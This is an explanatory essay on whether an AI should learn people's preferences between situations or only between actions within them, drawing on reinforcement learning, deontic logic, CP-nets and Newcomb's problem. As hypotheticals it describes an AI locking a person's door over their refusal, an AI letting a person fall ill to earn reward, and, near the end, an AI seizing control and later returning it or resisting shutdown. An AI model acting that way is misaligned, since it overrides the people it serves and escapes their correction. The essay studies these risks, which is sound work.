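# Should an AI learn which situations people prefer, or only which actions they prefer within them?

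## The question, its terms and a worked example

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can learn two kinds of preferences from the people it works for. A *situation preference* ranks situations against one another. For example, most people would rather be healthy than ill, and would rather own a car that runs than one that has broken down. A *within-situation preference*, or conditional preference, ranks the actions available in a given situation. A driver whose car has broken down would rather call a mechanic than walk home, and can prefer this even while wishing the car had never stopped.

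People who design AI systems have to decide whether a system should learn which situations people prefer or only which actions they prefer within them, and what it should do with that knowledge. A system that tries to bring about the situations people prefer may do a lot of good without being asked. It may also rearrange people's lives in the process, and researchers disagree about whether pursuing those situations gives it an incentive to manipulate people. A system that considers only the current choice seems more modest, but one might worry that it would fail to prevent avoidable problems.

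### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to get the highest total score it can. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject (2018), describes the task as learning "how to map situations to actions", and notes that in the most interesting cases an action affects the next situation as well as the immediate score. If actions never affected the next situation, an AI could not act on its preferences between situations.

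A *world-state* is a complete description of how things are at one time. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of its Spinning Up course, defines a state this way. Working systems usually use much less, such as a camera image or a few sensor readings. A *situation* is a world-state in which somebody has to choose, together with the options available. Those options can differ between situations. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, a robot that collects empty soda cans can search or wait when its battery is high, and can also recharge when it is low. Each option is an *action*. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, and a *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions over time.

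*Reward* is the number a learning system assigns to a single step. The *value* of a state, written V(s), is the total reward expected from that state onward. Chess shows how far apart the two can be. Sutton and Barto recommend rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program that earned reward for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and lose the game. A position in which the program is a queen ahead therefore has a reward of zero and, usually, a high value. (The word has a second life in writing about AI, as Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, warns: there "a value" is often a moral principle. Only the numerical sense matters here.)

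The last term is *advantage*. Write Q(s,a) for the total reward expected after taking action a in state s. Then

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

which measures how much better or worse the action is than the standard choice in the same state. Somebody has to decide what the standard choice is. In OpenAI's definition it is whatever the current policy would do on average. It can also be the best action available, and in that case, as *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes, advantage is the negative of *regret*, the amount by which a choice falls short of the best one. Whatever the standard, the subtraction removes the general level of the state and leaves only differences between actions within it. Advantage is thus the natural way to write down a within-situation preference, and value the natural way to write down a situation preference.

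### A person who may be ill

Suppose a person is either well or ill each day, and either takes medicine or takes nothing. The person scores the four kinds of day as follows.

| | Takes nothing | Takes medicine | Medicine minus nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Ill | 0 | 4 | +4 |

Each row shows the person's within-situation preference. When well, they prefer taking nothing by 2 points, because medicine has side effects and does them no good. When ill, they prefer taking medicine by 4 points. Comparing the rows gives the situation preference. With the best choice in each row, a well day scores 10 and an ill day scores 4, so the person prefers being well by 6 points a day. This ranking holds whichever actions they choose, because the worst well day (8) scores higher than the best ill day (4).

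The daily scores are rewards. To calculate values, we also need to know how long situations last. If an illness lasts three days whatever anyone does, then falling ill leads to three days worth 12 in total, compared with 30 for three well days. The sensible policy is "medicine when ill, nothing when well", and under that policy the trajectory "well, ill, well" collects 10 + 4 + 10 = 24.

### Three learners with the same table

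Now give this table to three AI systems that look after the person and differ only in what they do with it.

A *health maximiser* works to keep the person in the preferred situation. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the general design, which is to learn an explicit utility function (a numerical ranking of how things might go) from human behaviour and have the AI maximise it, in the hope that the AI will do better for people than they could do for themselves. Each ill day that the health maximiser prevents is worth 6 points, so it arranges vaccinations and keeps coughing visitors away. It might also lock the front door, because people who never go out catch fewer infections and a well day scores 10 in the table whether or not the door is locked.

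One can fairly object that the table is at fault, because "well" is a very coarse description and a full world-state would include the lock. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), illustrates this kind of fault with the story of King Midas, who is granted his wish that everything he touches turn to gold, but forgot about food and his daughter when he made it. Suppose, then, that a well day behind a locked door scores 7 instead of 10. With the door open, a person who is ill on a fraction f of days, and takes medicine on each of them, averages 10 − 6f. Locking the door now gives a higher average only if f is above one half.

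That is a big improvement, and at that level of illness the person's own scores favour staying in too, so the person might well ask for it. A health maximiser with a correct table and a person who sees the risks clearly would mostly agree. They disagree when the table leaves something out, or when the person misjudges the risk and refuses. Then the health maximiser locks the door anyway, because it takes a refusal into account only if somebody has given refusals a score.

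An *improvement maximiser* has a different objective. Each day it earns the difference between that day's score and the score that doing nothing would have produced. It earns 4 for giving medicine to an ill person, but at most 0 when the person is well, since medicine would then earn −2. Over thirty days it therefore earns 120 if the person is ill and nothing if the person is well, while the person's own total is 120 for the month of illness and 300 for the month of health. If the improvement maximiser can make the person ill, it gains by doing so, for example by not warning them that the milk in the fridge is spoiled.

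*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes this pattern in a cleaning robot that is rewarded for cleaning up messes and so might make messes on purpose. People have done much the same. According to *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), a French colonial programme in Hanoi tried to exterminate rats by paying for rat tails, and people started farming rats.

The improvement maximiser has learned within-situation preferences correctly. It goes wrong because it adds up daily improvements without subtracting anything for causing the illness. Advantage in the full sense includes that harm, because Q counts what happens afterwards. Suppose a person is well on the first day and takes nothing, scoring 10. Overnight the AI causes an infection, and on the second day the person is ill and takes medicine, scoring 4. The total is 14, whereas leaving the person alone would have given 20.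 If "do nothing" is the standard choice, the infection has an advantage of −10, since it turns an untreated day worth 10 into an untreated day worth 0. The medicine has an advantage of 4, so the sum is −6, which is exactly the harm done. If the best choice is the standard, the infection has an advantage of −6 and the medicine has an advantage of 0, which gives the same sum.

Suppose instead that each day is still scored separately, but each action is compared with the best one available that day. The right action now scores 0 in either row, and the wrong one scores −2 or −4. The system no longer gains by making the person ill, but it also gains nothing by keeping them well, so it has no reason to prefer either row.

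The remaining system, a *choice follower*, does only what the person would want done in the situation at hand. The Arbital article *Approval directed agents* describes one version, in which an agent named Arthur estimates how a human named Hugh would rate each possible action and chooses on that basis. The choice follower brings medicine to an ill person and leaves a well person in peace. It does not lock the door, because the person would object if asked. In the simplest case, where today's action doesn't affect tomorrow's health, it only needs to know which action is better within each row and never has to compare the two rows.

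### Prevention is an action too

The choice follower in that last description need not be short-sighted. During an epidemic, it could offer vaccines as well as medicine, because well people can get vaccinated and often want to.

We can work out when from the table. Suppose that taking the medicine while well also guarantees a well day tomorrow, and that without it the person will be ill tomorrow with probability p. Taking it gives 8 today and 10 tomorrow, a total of 18. Taking nothing gives 10 today and, on average, 10 − 6p tomorrow, a total of 20 − 6p. The medicine is therefore the better choice whenever p is above one third. If the illness would last ten days instead of one, the threshold falls to one in thirty. When p is above the threshold, a well person who reasons this way wants the medicine now, and a choice follower would fetch it.

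So a preference about what to do today can include a preference about which situation to be in tomorrow. The 6 in that calculation is the difference between the rows. The choice follower is not permitted to act on that difference by means the person would not want used. If a person who dreads infection asks it to lock the door, it will do so.

How much foresight a choice follower shows depends on whose judgement it follows and how well considered that judgement is. Suppose the true chance of illness tomorrow is one half, but the person guesses one fifth and declines the medicine. A choice follower that defers to this snap judgement loses an expected point over the two days (17 instead of 18). It could instead follow what the person would want after thinking the matter through with good information. A short forum post, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, illustrates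 the difference with AlphaZero, a game-playing program. AlphaZero has a network that proposes a next move at once, and a search procedure that examines many continuations before choosing one. Both produce only the next move, but the search looks much further ahead to find it. To follow the person's reflective preferences, however, the AI must guess at a judgement that nobody has actually made, and a bad guess could override the person.

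### What data reveal, what an AI represents and what it pursues

The question of whether an AI should learn situation preferences runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is what human behaviour could tell an AI about either kind of preference. A single choice often fits several explanations. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case she would rather have a healthier ice cream. Many comparisons also hold the situation fixed. Lambert gives two poems that language models wrote when asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and asks which is better. A reader's answer ranks the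 two poems but leaves open whether the reader wants to be reading poems at all. Similarly, adding 10 to both scores in the ill row of the medical table would rank illness above health without changing any day's choice between medicine and nothing. Shah, in the doctoral dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, argues that an AI can also learn about preferences from the state in which it finds the world. A bathroom cabinet full of vitamins, for example, might suggest that its owner cares about health.

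Another question is which facts about people's preferences the AI represents, meaning that it stores them and can use them in its predictions. The health maximiser, the improvement maximiser and the choice follower need not differ in this respect, since each can store the whole table. Even the choice follower can use the situation preference. Without an estimate of how much people prefer health to illness, it would have trouble predicting whether a well person wants a vaccine, so a rule against learning situation preferences would make it worse at its job.

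What the AI pursues is a separate question from what it learns. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" The paper proposes that the robot maximise the human's reward while uncertain what that reward is, and learn about it from the human as they work together. This keeps the robot from wanting coffee for itself, but its objective is still the human's reward, including whatever that reward implies about which situations are better. A robot with the same knowledge could instead make a cup only when somebody in the kitchen would want it to.

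## Preferences that hold only given a situation

Logicians worked out what it means to prefer something given a situation while studying obligations. Lewis (2000), in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy*, explains the idea with a robbery. It ought not to happen that somebody robs you, so it also ought not to happen that somebody robs you and a passer-by then helps. But given that somebody has robbed you, the passer-by ought to help. The robbery rules out the best outcomes, and the passer-by helps in the best of the remaining ones.

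### Best, given the condition

We can make this exact by ranking a set of *possible worlds* from best to worst, where each world is a complete way things could go (closer to a trajectory than to a world-state). Then A is best given B when, among the worlds where B is true, A is true in all the best ones. Spohn (1975), in *An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic*, credits this account to Bengt Hansson, who published it in 1969. Lewis's version requires a world where A and B are both true that ranks above every world where B is true and A is false. The two versions disagree only if B is impossible or if the worlds where B is true keep getting better without end. Lewis makes no assumption about where the ranking comes from, so it can come from one person's preferences or from a moral code.

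The medical table from the previous section ranks four worlds, from best to worst: well and untreated, well and treated, ill and treated, ill and untreated. Given illness, treatment is best, because the treated world ranks above the untreated one. Given health, no treatment is best. When neither illness nor health is given, the best world is the one where the person is well and untreated.

Adding detail to a condition can change which action is preferred. Taking a medicine may be best for someone who is ill, but not for someone who is ill and allergic to it. Parent (2021) points out in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* that "best given B" does not imply "best given B and C" in these logics. A conditional preference can therefore be unreliable if the description of the situation leaves out a relevant detail.

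The definition also makes everything best given itself. The best worlds in which somebody robs you are all worlds in which somebody robs you, so robbery is best given robbery. This absurd-sounding result is harmless as long as nobody reads "best given B" as praise for B.

### Six rankings that fit the same choices

A single ranking of all the worlds determines every conditional preference. The best worlds given B are the highest-ranked worlds where B is true. Lewis shows that the conditional preferences also determine the ranking, provided that any condition is allowed. Any two worlds can then be compared under the condition "one of these two is the actual world". Whichever is best given that condition is at least as good as the other, and comparing every pair this way rebuilds the whole ranking.

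Conditions that only compare worlds within the same situation are not enough for this. The four medical worlds form six pairs, and only two are within a situation. The other four compare a well world with an ill one, and nobody faces that choice when deciding whether to use the medicine.

Suppose an AI knows only the order within each situation. There are 24 ways to rank four worlds without ties. Half of them put "untreated" above "treated" for a well person, and half of those put "treated" above "untreated" for an ill person, so six rankings are consistent with what the AI knows.

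| Ranking, best to worst | Which situation is better? |
|---|---|
| well untreated, well treated, ill treated, ill untreated | Well, whatever the person does |
| well untreated, ill treated, well treated, ill untreated | It depends on the action |
| well untreated, ill treated, ill untreated, well treated | It depends on the action |
| ill treated, well untreated, well treated, ill untreated | It depends on the action |
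| ill treated, well untreated, ill untreated, well treated | It depends on the action |
| ill treated, ill untreated, well untreated, well treated | Ill, whatever the person does |

People with any of these rankings take medicine when ill and nothing when well, even those in the last row, who would rather be ill. The number of rankings consistent with the same preferences within each situation grows quickly, to 70 for two situations with four actions each and 1,680 for three situations with three actions each. Data about people's choices has the same gap whenever each choice is made within a single situation.

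An AI could also decline to pick one of the six rankings and leave the four cross-situation pairs unranked. "Best" then becomes ambiguous between what Parent calls an *optimal* world, which is at least as good as every alternative, and a *maximal* one, which no alternative beats. With the cross-situation pairs unranked, no world is optimal overall, but "well untreated" and "ill treated" are both maximal. Within each situation, the same world is still both optimal and maximal, so the AI can fully advise a well person or an ill one, but it can't advise on whether to be well or ill.

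### Acting well in a bad situation

The ranking account got its hardest tests from *contrary-to-duty* obligations, which apply when somebody has already done something wrong. "If you have hurt your friend, you should apologise" is one of the examples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such sentences cause trouble for logic. His example has four parts:

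1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

All four sentences could easily be true together, and none seems to follow from the others. Standard deontic logic (the textbook logic of obligation) only sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In it, sentences 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, while sentences 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. Writing both conditionals in the same form avoids the contradiction, but then one of the four sentences follows from another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains.

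A ranking with more than two levels solves the problem. Parent puts the world where Jones goes and tells his neighbours at the top, the worlds where he goes without telling them or neither goes nor tells them in the middle, and the world where he tells them but stays at home at the bottom. Sentence 3 is about the best of the worlds where Jones stays at home, and in that world he keeps quiet. But in the best world overall he tells his neighbours, so sentences 3 and 4 no longer yield a plain obligation to keep quiet.

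If nobody may ever drop the "if", the conditional seems useless to a person who has to act, a worry that *Deontic Logic* also discusses. A common reply is that one may drop it once the condition holds and nobody can change that. Suppose you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you will see her on Saturday either way. Until Friday, you ought to keep the promise. If Friday passes and you have not kept it, you ought to apologise. Similarly, a within-situation preference can guide an AI once nobody can change the situation. Before that, prevention is still an option, as with the vaccines in the previous section.

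The philosopher James Forrester sharpened the puzzle in 1984 with a case known as "gentle murder". *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin, 2023) sets out the steps. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Smith does murder Jones, so he ought to murder him gently. A gentle murder is a murder, and whatever follows from something obligatory is supposed to be obligatory too, so Smith ought to murder Jones.

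On the ranking account, worlds without the murder come first, then worlds with a gentle murder, then worlds with a violent one. So it is true that Smith should murder gently if he murders at all. The argument goes wrong when it drops the "if", because Smith can still refrain. Joaquin prefers a different diagnosis, on which obligations attach to commands rather than to facts, and reports that philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Whichever diagnosis is right, an AI should store a conditional preference together with its condition. If a doctor tells a patient to inject heroin only with clean needles, a system that stored the advice without its condition would wrongly conclude that the doctor recommends heroin.

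### Other things equal

People often state preferences with an unspoken "other things being equal". The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright built a logic on this idea in 1963. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2008) gives the example of someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, other things being equal. They prefer the raincoat when they have boots in both cases, and when they have boots in neither. This doesn't tell us whether they prefer a raincoat without boots to an umbrella with boots. The paper groups possible worlds that agree on everything else into classes, and compares worlds only within a class. If each class is a situation, only rankings within situations remain. However, von Wright's preferences must be the same in every class, while the preference for medicine reverses between health and illness.

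Conditional preference networks, or *CP-nets*, allow such flips. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues designed them to help software learn people's preferences from simple statements (*CP-nets*, 2011). For each feature of an outcome, the user says which other features affect their preference about it, then ranks its possible values for every combination of those other features' values. Each ranking applies with everything else held fixed.

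In their first example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. If the soup is the situation and the wine is the action, the two wine preferences alone leave six possible rankings, as in the medical case. The soup preference adds two comparisons between situations, one with white wine and one with red, and the diner prefers fish soup in both. Only one ranking then remains, from best to worst: fish with white, fish with red, vegetable with red, vegetable with white. In the same way, "I'd rather be well than ill, whatever I take" would single out the first row of the table above. It would not show how strong that preference is, which the decision about preventive medicine in the previous section depended on.

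Now add a main course. The diner prefers meat to fish, and wants fish soup before meat but vegetable soup before fish. There are eight possible dinners and so 28 pairs, and the network ranks all but one. The unranked pair is

- meat, with vegetable soup and white wine;
- fish, with vegetable soup and red wine.

The first dinner has the better main course, but the wrong soup for it and the wrong wine for the soup. The second has the worse main course with the right soup and wine. Ranking them requires knowing how much a better main course is worth compared with a well-matched soup and wine.

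Often nobody needs to know this, because Boutilier and colleagues show that a single pass through a network like this one, setting each feature after those that affect it, finds the best outcome consistent with any facts already fixed. The pass gives meat and red wine if the kitchen has only vegetable soup, but it gives fish soup if the soup is still undecided. They also describe a system for displaying medical records that treats the viewer's latest choices as fixed and arranges everything else as the record's author would prefer. So one stored network could serve either the choice follower or the health maximiser, depending on which features the system sets itself.

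*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) uses these networks for rules about bad situations. In its example, a town forbids dogs but requires a fence around any house that has one. Having a dog and a fence is better than having a dog and no fence, but worse than having no dog. The paper also distinguishes two reasons why a pair of outcomes may have no ranking. In the weaker case, chains of comparisons link the two outcomes indirectly but don't settle which is better, as with the two dinners. In the stronger case, no chain links them. Rankings inside separate situations leave gaps of the stronger kind, which Calegari and colleagues consider hard to repair because the missing information is what people prefer.

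If someone's preferences don't rank two situations, treating the person as indifferent between them can produce a contradiction, as Boutilier and colleagues show. Suppose someone is indifferent between health and illness, other things equal, but wants medicine only when ill. They prefer being healthy and untreated to being healthy and treated, which they consider as good as being ill and treated. They prefer that to being ill and untreated, which they consider as good as being healthy and untreated, so the ranking is circular. An agent designed to have no preference between situations therefore needs a different definition of "no preference", such as leaving the situations unranked.

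### Three things called conditional

In the sense used so far, the condition limits which options are available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives the example of a person who prefers fish to meat and meat to vegetarian food. In a steakhouse that serves only steak and salad, this person prefers steak, but their ranking of the three foods has not changed.

A preference can also depend on a fact that the person doesn't know. In another example from *Preference Logic*, somebody wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that the cook used old fish, and no longer wants it. The person's belief about the sushi changed, but they presumably preferred fresh sushi to none, and none to bad sushi, all along. An AI that knows the fish is old can tell them.

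Tastes themselves can also depend on the situation. Stuart Armstrong's short post *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* describes someone who likes apples on weekdays and oranges at weekends, or who wants oranges only after a week of apples. We can express this as a fixed ranking by including the past week in each world, so that "an orange after a week of apples" has its own place. Finding out what that ranking is is harder, because someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow may wrongly expect to want apples again. Armstrong takes this as a strong practical reason to assess preferences over time rather than at one moment. By the same reasoning, an AI learning what people prefer when they are ill should not rely only on what they predict while they are well.

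## Acts and outcomes in decision theory

A conditional preference helps a person who knows which situation they are in. But someone who wakes up with a slight headache may have to decide whether to take the medicine without knowing whether they are ill. Decision theory covers choices like this, using what a person believes and wants to work out which option they should prefer. Leonard Savage (in 1954) and Richard Jeffrey (in 1965) produced its two best-known versions, which give situations quite different roles.

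### Savage: an act is worth what its outcomes are worth

Savage starts from *states* and outcomes. States are features of the world that the chooser is unsure about and cannot control. Outcomes are the good or bad things that finally matter to the chooser. An act is then a function from states to outcomes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), going for a stroll without an umbrella gives a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable wet one if it rains. The value of an act f is its *expected utility*,

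U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) × P(s),

where the sum runs over the states s, P(s) is the probability of each state, and u(f(s)) measures how good the resulting outcome is. Nothing in the formula gives the act any value of its own.

The medical table from the first section has this form. Being well or ill is the state, taking medicine or nothing is the act, and the scores are utilities. If the person thinks they are ill with probability q, taking nothing is worth 10(1 − q) and taking medicine is worth 8(1 − q) + 4q. The difference is

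U(medicine) − U(nothing) = −2(1 − q) + 4q = 6q − 2,

so they should take the medicine when q is above one third. The only scores left in the calculation are −2 and +4, the person's preferences within each situation, weighted by how likely each situation is. So although Savage values acts entirely by their outcomes, his chooser can ignore which situation is better, provided that the act has no effect on which situation they are in.

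Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows what goes wrong without that proviso. A student reasons that studying is a waste whether she is going to pass or fail. In Schwarz's numbers, not studying is better by 4 points if she passes (5 against 1) and by 6 points if she fails (−2 against −8). But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies, and only 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. Her mistake was to treat passing and failing as situations she would be in whether or not she studied. Savage's theory needs states that the acts don't influence, so a smoker deciding whether to quit should not use "I die young" as a state, but could use the way their body reacts to tobacco.

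Savage still needs utilities that compare outcomes from different states, so he assumes that the chooser has preferences among all functions from states to outcomes, including those nobody could perform. If lemonade is better on hot days, the outcomes have to be as specific as "lemonade in hot weather", and one of the acts in the ranking then provides lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. *Decision Theory* describes this as an internal tension in Savage's framework. In the medical case, such an act would give an ill person a well person's day. Preferences about acts like that would settle the cross-situation pairs that left six rankings open in the previous section, but nobody ever faces the choice. Decisions about prevention, such as whether to have a vaccine, can settle some of these pairs with acts that people can perform.

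### Jeffrey: acts and situations on one scale

Jeffrey drops the division between acts, states and outcomes. In his theory, people believe and want *propositions*, such as "it rains on Saturday", and an act is simply a proposition that the person has the power to make true. The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is given p:

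Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p).

This puts acts and situations on a single scale. Suppose the person in the medical example nearly always takes medicine when ill and nothing when well. "I am ill today" then has a desirability of about 4, and "I am well today" about 10. "I take medicine today" also has a desirability of about 4, and "I take nothing today" about 10, because the person takes medicine almost only on ill days and nothing almost only on well days.

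Desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. If a relative reads in a person's diary that they took medicine on Tuesday, that is bad news because it suggests the person was ill, even though the medicine did them good. Someone who already knows they are ill has had that bad news, and only has to compare "ill, with medicine", which has a desirability of 4, with "ill, without medicine", which has a desirability of 0.

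Jeffrey's formula applies directly to the student's choice, because it lets the probability of passing depend on whether she studies. It also doesn't require impossible acts. But how good a situation is overall no longer cancels out when acts are compared. If an act is evidence that the chooser is in a good situation, the formula rates the act higher, even if the act did nothing to bring the situation about.

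### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the choice depends entirely on that credit, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already guessed what you will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that you would take that box alone. You know all this, and that the predictions are 99% accurate.

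| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Both minus one | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |

*Evidential* decision theorists, who follow Jeffrey, weight each payoff by its probability given the act:

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

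So they take one box. The predictor needn't be anywhere near this good, since any accuracy above 50.05% gives the same answer.

*Causal* decision theorists point out that your choice can't change what is in the box. Let m be the probability that it is full. Taking it alone is worth $1,000,000m, and taking both is worth $1,000,000m + $1,000. Taking both gains $1,000 whatever m is, just as how good or bad an ill day was overall made no difference to the choice about medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper said in 1978 that the evidential calculation measures an act's value as news, while the causal one measures how effectively the act achieves the chooser's goals.

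Both camps would rather face a full box than an empty one, whatever they do next, because the worst result with a full box ($1,000,000) beats the best result with an empty one ($1,000). They would also take both boxes if they could see inside. They therefore have the same preferences between situations and within them, yet they choose differently when the box is closed. Causal theorists agree that facing a full box is much better, but they deny that this is a reason to take only one box, because taking one box doesn't put anybody in that situation.

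Schwarz argues for taking both boxes by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to have as much money as possible. The friend will tell you to take both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. Since you already know the advice, you can follow it without having the friend.

Schwarz also sets an exercise in which the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the box unless you pay 100,000. An evidential theorist should pay. After seeing the contents, they would take both boxes, so refusing to pay is strong evidence that the box is empty. They can expect 11,000 if they refuse, and 890,000 if they pay and then take one box. Paying to remain ignorant of one's situation seems perverse, especially when one knows what one would do in either case, though someone who finds one-boxing obvious may just see the payment as the price of a million dollars.

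### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers question whether two-boxing is smart, since they end up with a million and two-boxers end up with a thousand. Lewis, a two-boxer, replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that nobody offered him a million. His opaque box was already empty when he chose, because the predictor had reserved the riches for people Lewis considers irrational. Schwarz compares this with air travel. People who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket won't make anyone rich. The one-boxers who got $1,000,000 could have taken both boxes and got $1,001,000.

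Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the argument as a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The two-boxer concludes that the mark of rationality is the wealth a person creates in the long run rather than the wealth they have. This distinction is close to the one between advantage and value. A full box has a high value, but a choice's advantage is measured against the best choice available in the same situation, so two-boxing scores 0 and one-boxing scores −1,000 whether or not the box is full.

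Lewis doesn't think his answer should convince a one-boxer. He argues that the two sides can't even agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. Suppose a predictor announces that it will give a million to anyone who is about to make the choice that evidential theorists consider irrational. The announcement makes that choice excellent news, and therefore rational by their standard. The predictor would have to reward a choice that is both rational and irrational, which is impossible. So a one-boxer can consistently deny that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and Lewis concludes that "it's a standoff".

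One way to ease the disagreement is to judge policies instead of single acts. If you can settle today how you would choose, and the predictor examines you tonight, your policy affects what goes into the box. A one-boxing policy is then worth 990,000 and a two-boxing policy 11,000, even if we count only causal effects. *Causal Decision Theory* describes a view on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but still irrational to take only one when the time comes.

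Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* goes further and treats the chooser as a computation that may be correlated with other computations. The Alignment Forum article *Newcomb's Problem* gives the resulting rule as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." Both the predictor's guess and your act depend on that output, so under this rule you should take one box even if you never prepared. Critics can still object that you could have taken the other $1,000 as well.

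Preferences between situations matter again when judging policies, because a policy can affect which situations its owner meets, even without a supernatural predictor. If a doctor would break a patient's confidence whenever it helped in the case at hand, patients may stop confiding in that doctor. Each disclosure could be the best act in its situation, even though the policy of making them leads to worse situations. An AI that people can predict faces the same problem, even if it only ever evaluates the actions available now.

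### Any behaviour maximises something

So far, the money has been the outcome and taking the boxes has been the act. Decision theory doesn't require this division. Savage wants outcomes to include everything that matters to the chooser, and an act can matter in itself. The first section already counted a locked door as part of the outcome when it gave a well day behind one a score of 7 instead of 10. If outcomes can include the act, or everything that happens from beginning to end, it is unclear what it means to care about outcomes rather than acts.

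This became an issue in AI because of *coherence arguments*, which are meant to show that an agent must act as if it were maximising a utility function to avoid defeating its own purposes. A well-known one appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, and Byrnes (2021) retells it in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. A restaurant customer will pay a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, a cent to swap pineapple for mushroom, and a cent to swap mushroom for onion. After three hundred swaps, the customer is three dollars poorer and has the same onion pizza. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. Someone whose preferences run in a circle can lose money without limit through trades they consider improvements, and the usual conclusion is that rational preferences don't run in circles.

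The argument assumes that the customer cares which pizza they end up with. Byrnes imagines a customer who doesn't care about pizza but enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen. This customer pays only three dollars for three hundred trips and gets what they want. The swaps are the same in both stories, so we can't tell from them whether the customer is being foolish.

Byrnes credits the general point to a 2018 post by Rohin Shah. If an agent may have preferences about whole histories of the universe, then any behaviour is the best behaviour for some utility function. To prove this, take any policy and give a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent follows it and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy then maximises utility. The standard theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s doesn't rule this out. It shows that somebody with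 orderly preferences about gambles on a set of outcomes acts as if maximising expected utility, but whoever applies the theorem has to decide what the outcomes are.

We can therefore describe both the health maximiser and the choice follower from the first section as maximising a utility function. The health maximiser maximises the number of days on which the person is well, while the choice follower maximises the number of its own actions that the person would want. Even if a competent AI must maximise some utility function, it doesn't follow that it must prefer some situations to others. The two AIs still differ in what their utility functions measure, and people who use a coherence argument to predict an AI's behaviour need an additional reason to expect one kind of function or the other.

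### Future states and everything else

Byrnes distinguishes *preferences over future states* from other preferences. An agent with preferences over future states chooses between two courses of action by comparing the states of the world after they are over, usually long after. Other preferences may also depend on what happens along the way. He made the distinction because he doubts that an AI that cares only about future states would let people switch it off.

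His example is the difference between "the humans will remain in control" and "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". An AI could satisfy the second description by taking power now and handing it back much later. This suggests testing whether the agent ever strictly prefers one of two histories that end in the same state. If it does, its preferences aren't only about the end state.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
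|---|---|---|---|
| History A | People in control | People in control | People in control |
| History B | People in control | AI in control | People in control |

An agent that cares only whether people are in control in year 3 must be indifferent between A and B, but one that wants people to *remain* in control prefers A.

The test works because "people in control" is a very coarse description. A complete description of the world in year 3 would include people's memories and records of year 2, so A and B would end in different states. A commenter on the post went further, arguing that because the laws of physics are reversible, a ranking of sufficiently detailed end states can imitate a ranking of histories. The distinction between future states and everything else therefore depends on leaving most traces of the past out of the description of a state. This is often reasonable, since someone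 who asks for lots of paperclips doesn't mean to specify the footprints left by whoever made them, but a designer has to choose deliberately what to leave out.

The commenter also argued that histories can leave out something people want. Suppose an AI asks permission before it locks the front door, and the person happens to agree every time. The history is the same whether or not the AI would have accepted a refusal, but most people would care a good deal about which kind of AI they had. The difference lies in the AI's policy, which includes what it would do in situations that never arise. Byrnes replied that a full enough history would include the AI's own workings, and so would show what it was trying to do. As before, a richer description removes the contrast, but only if someone includes the AI's workings in it.

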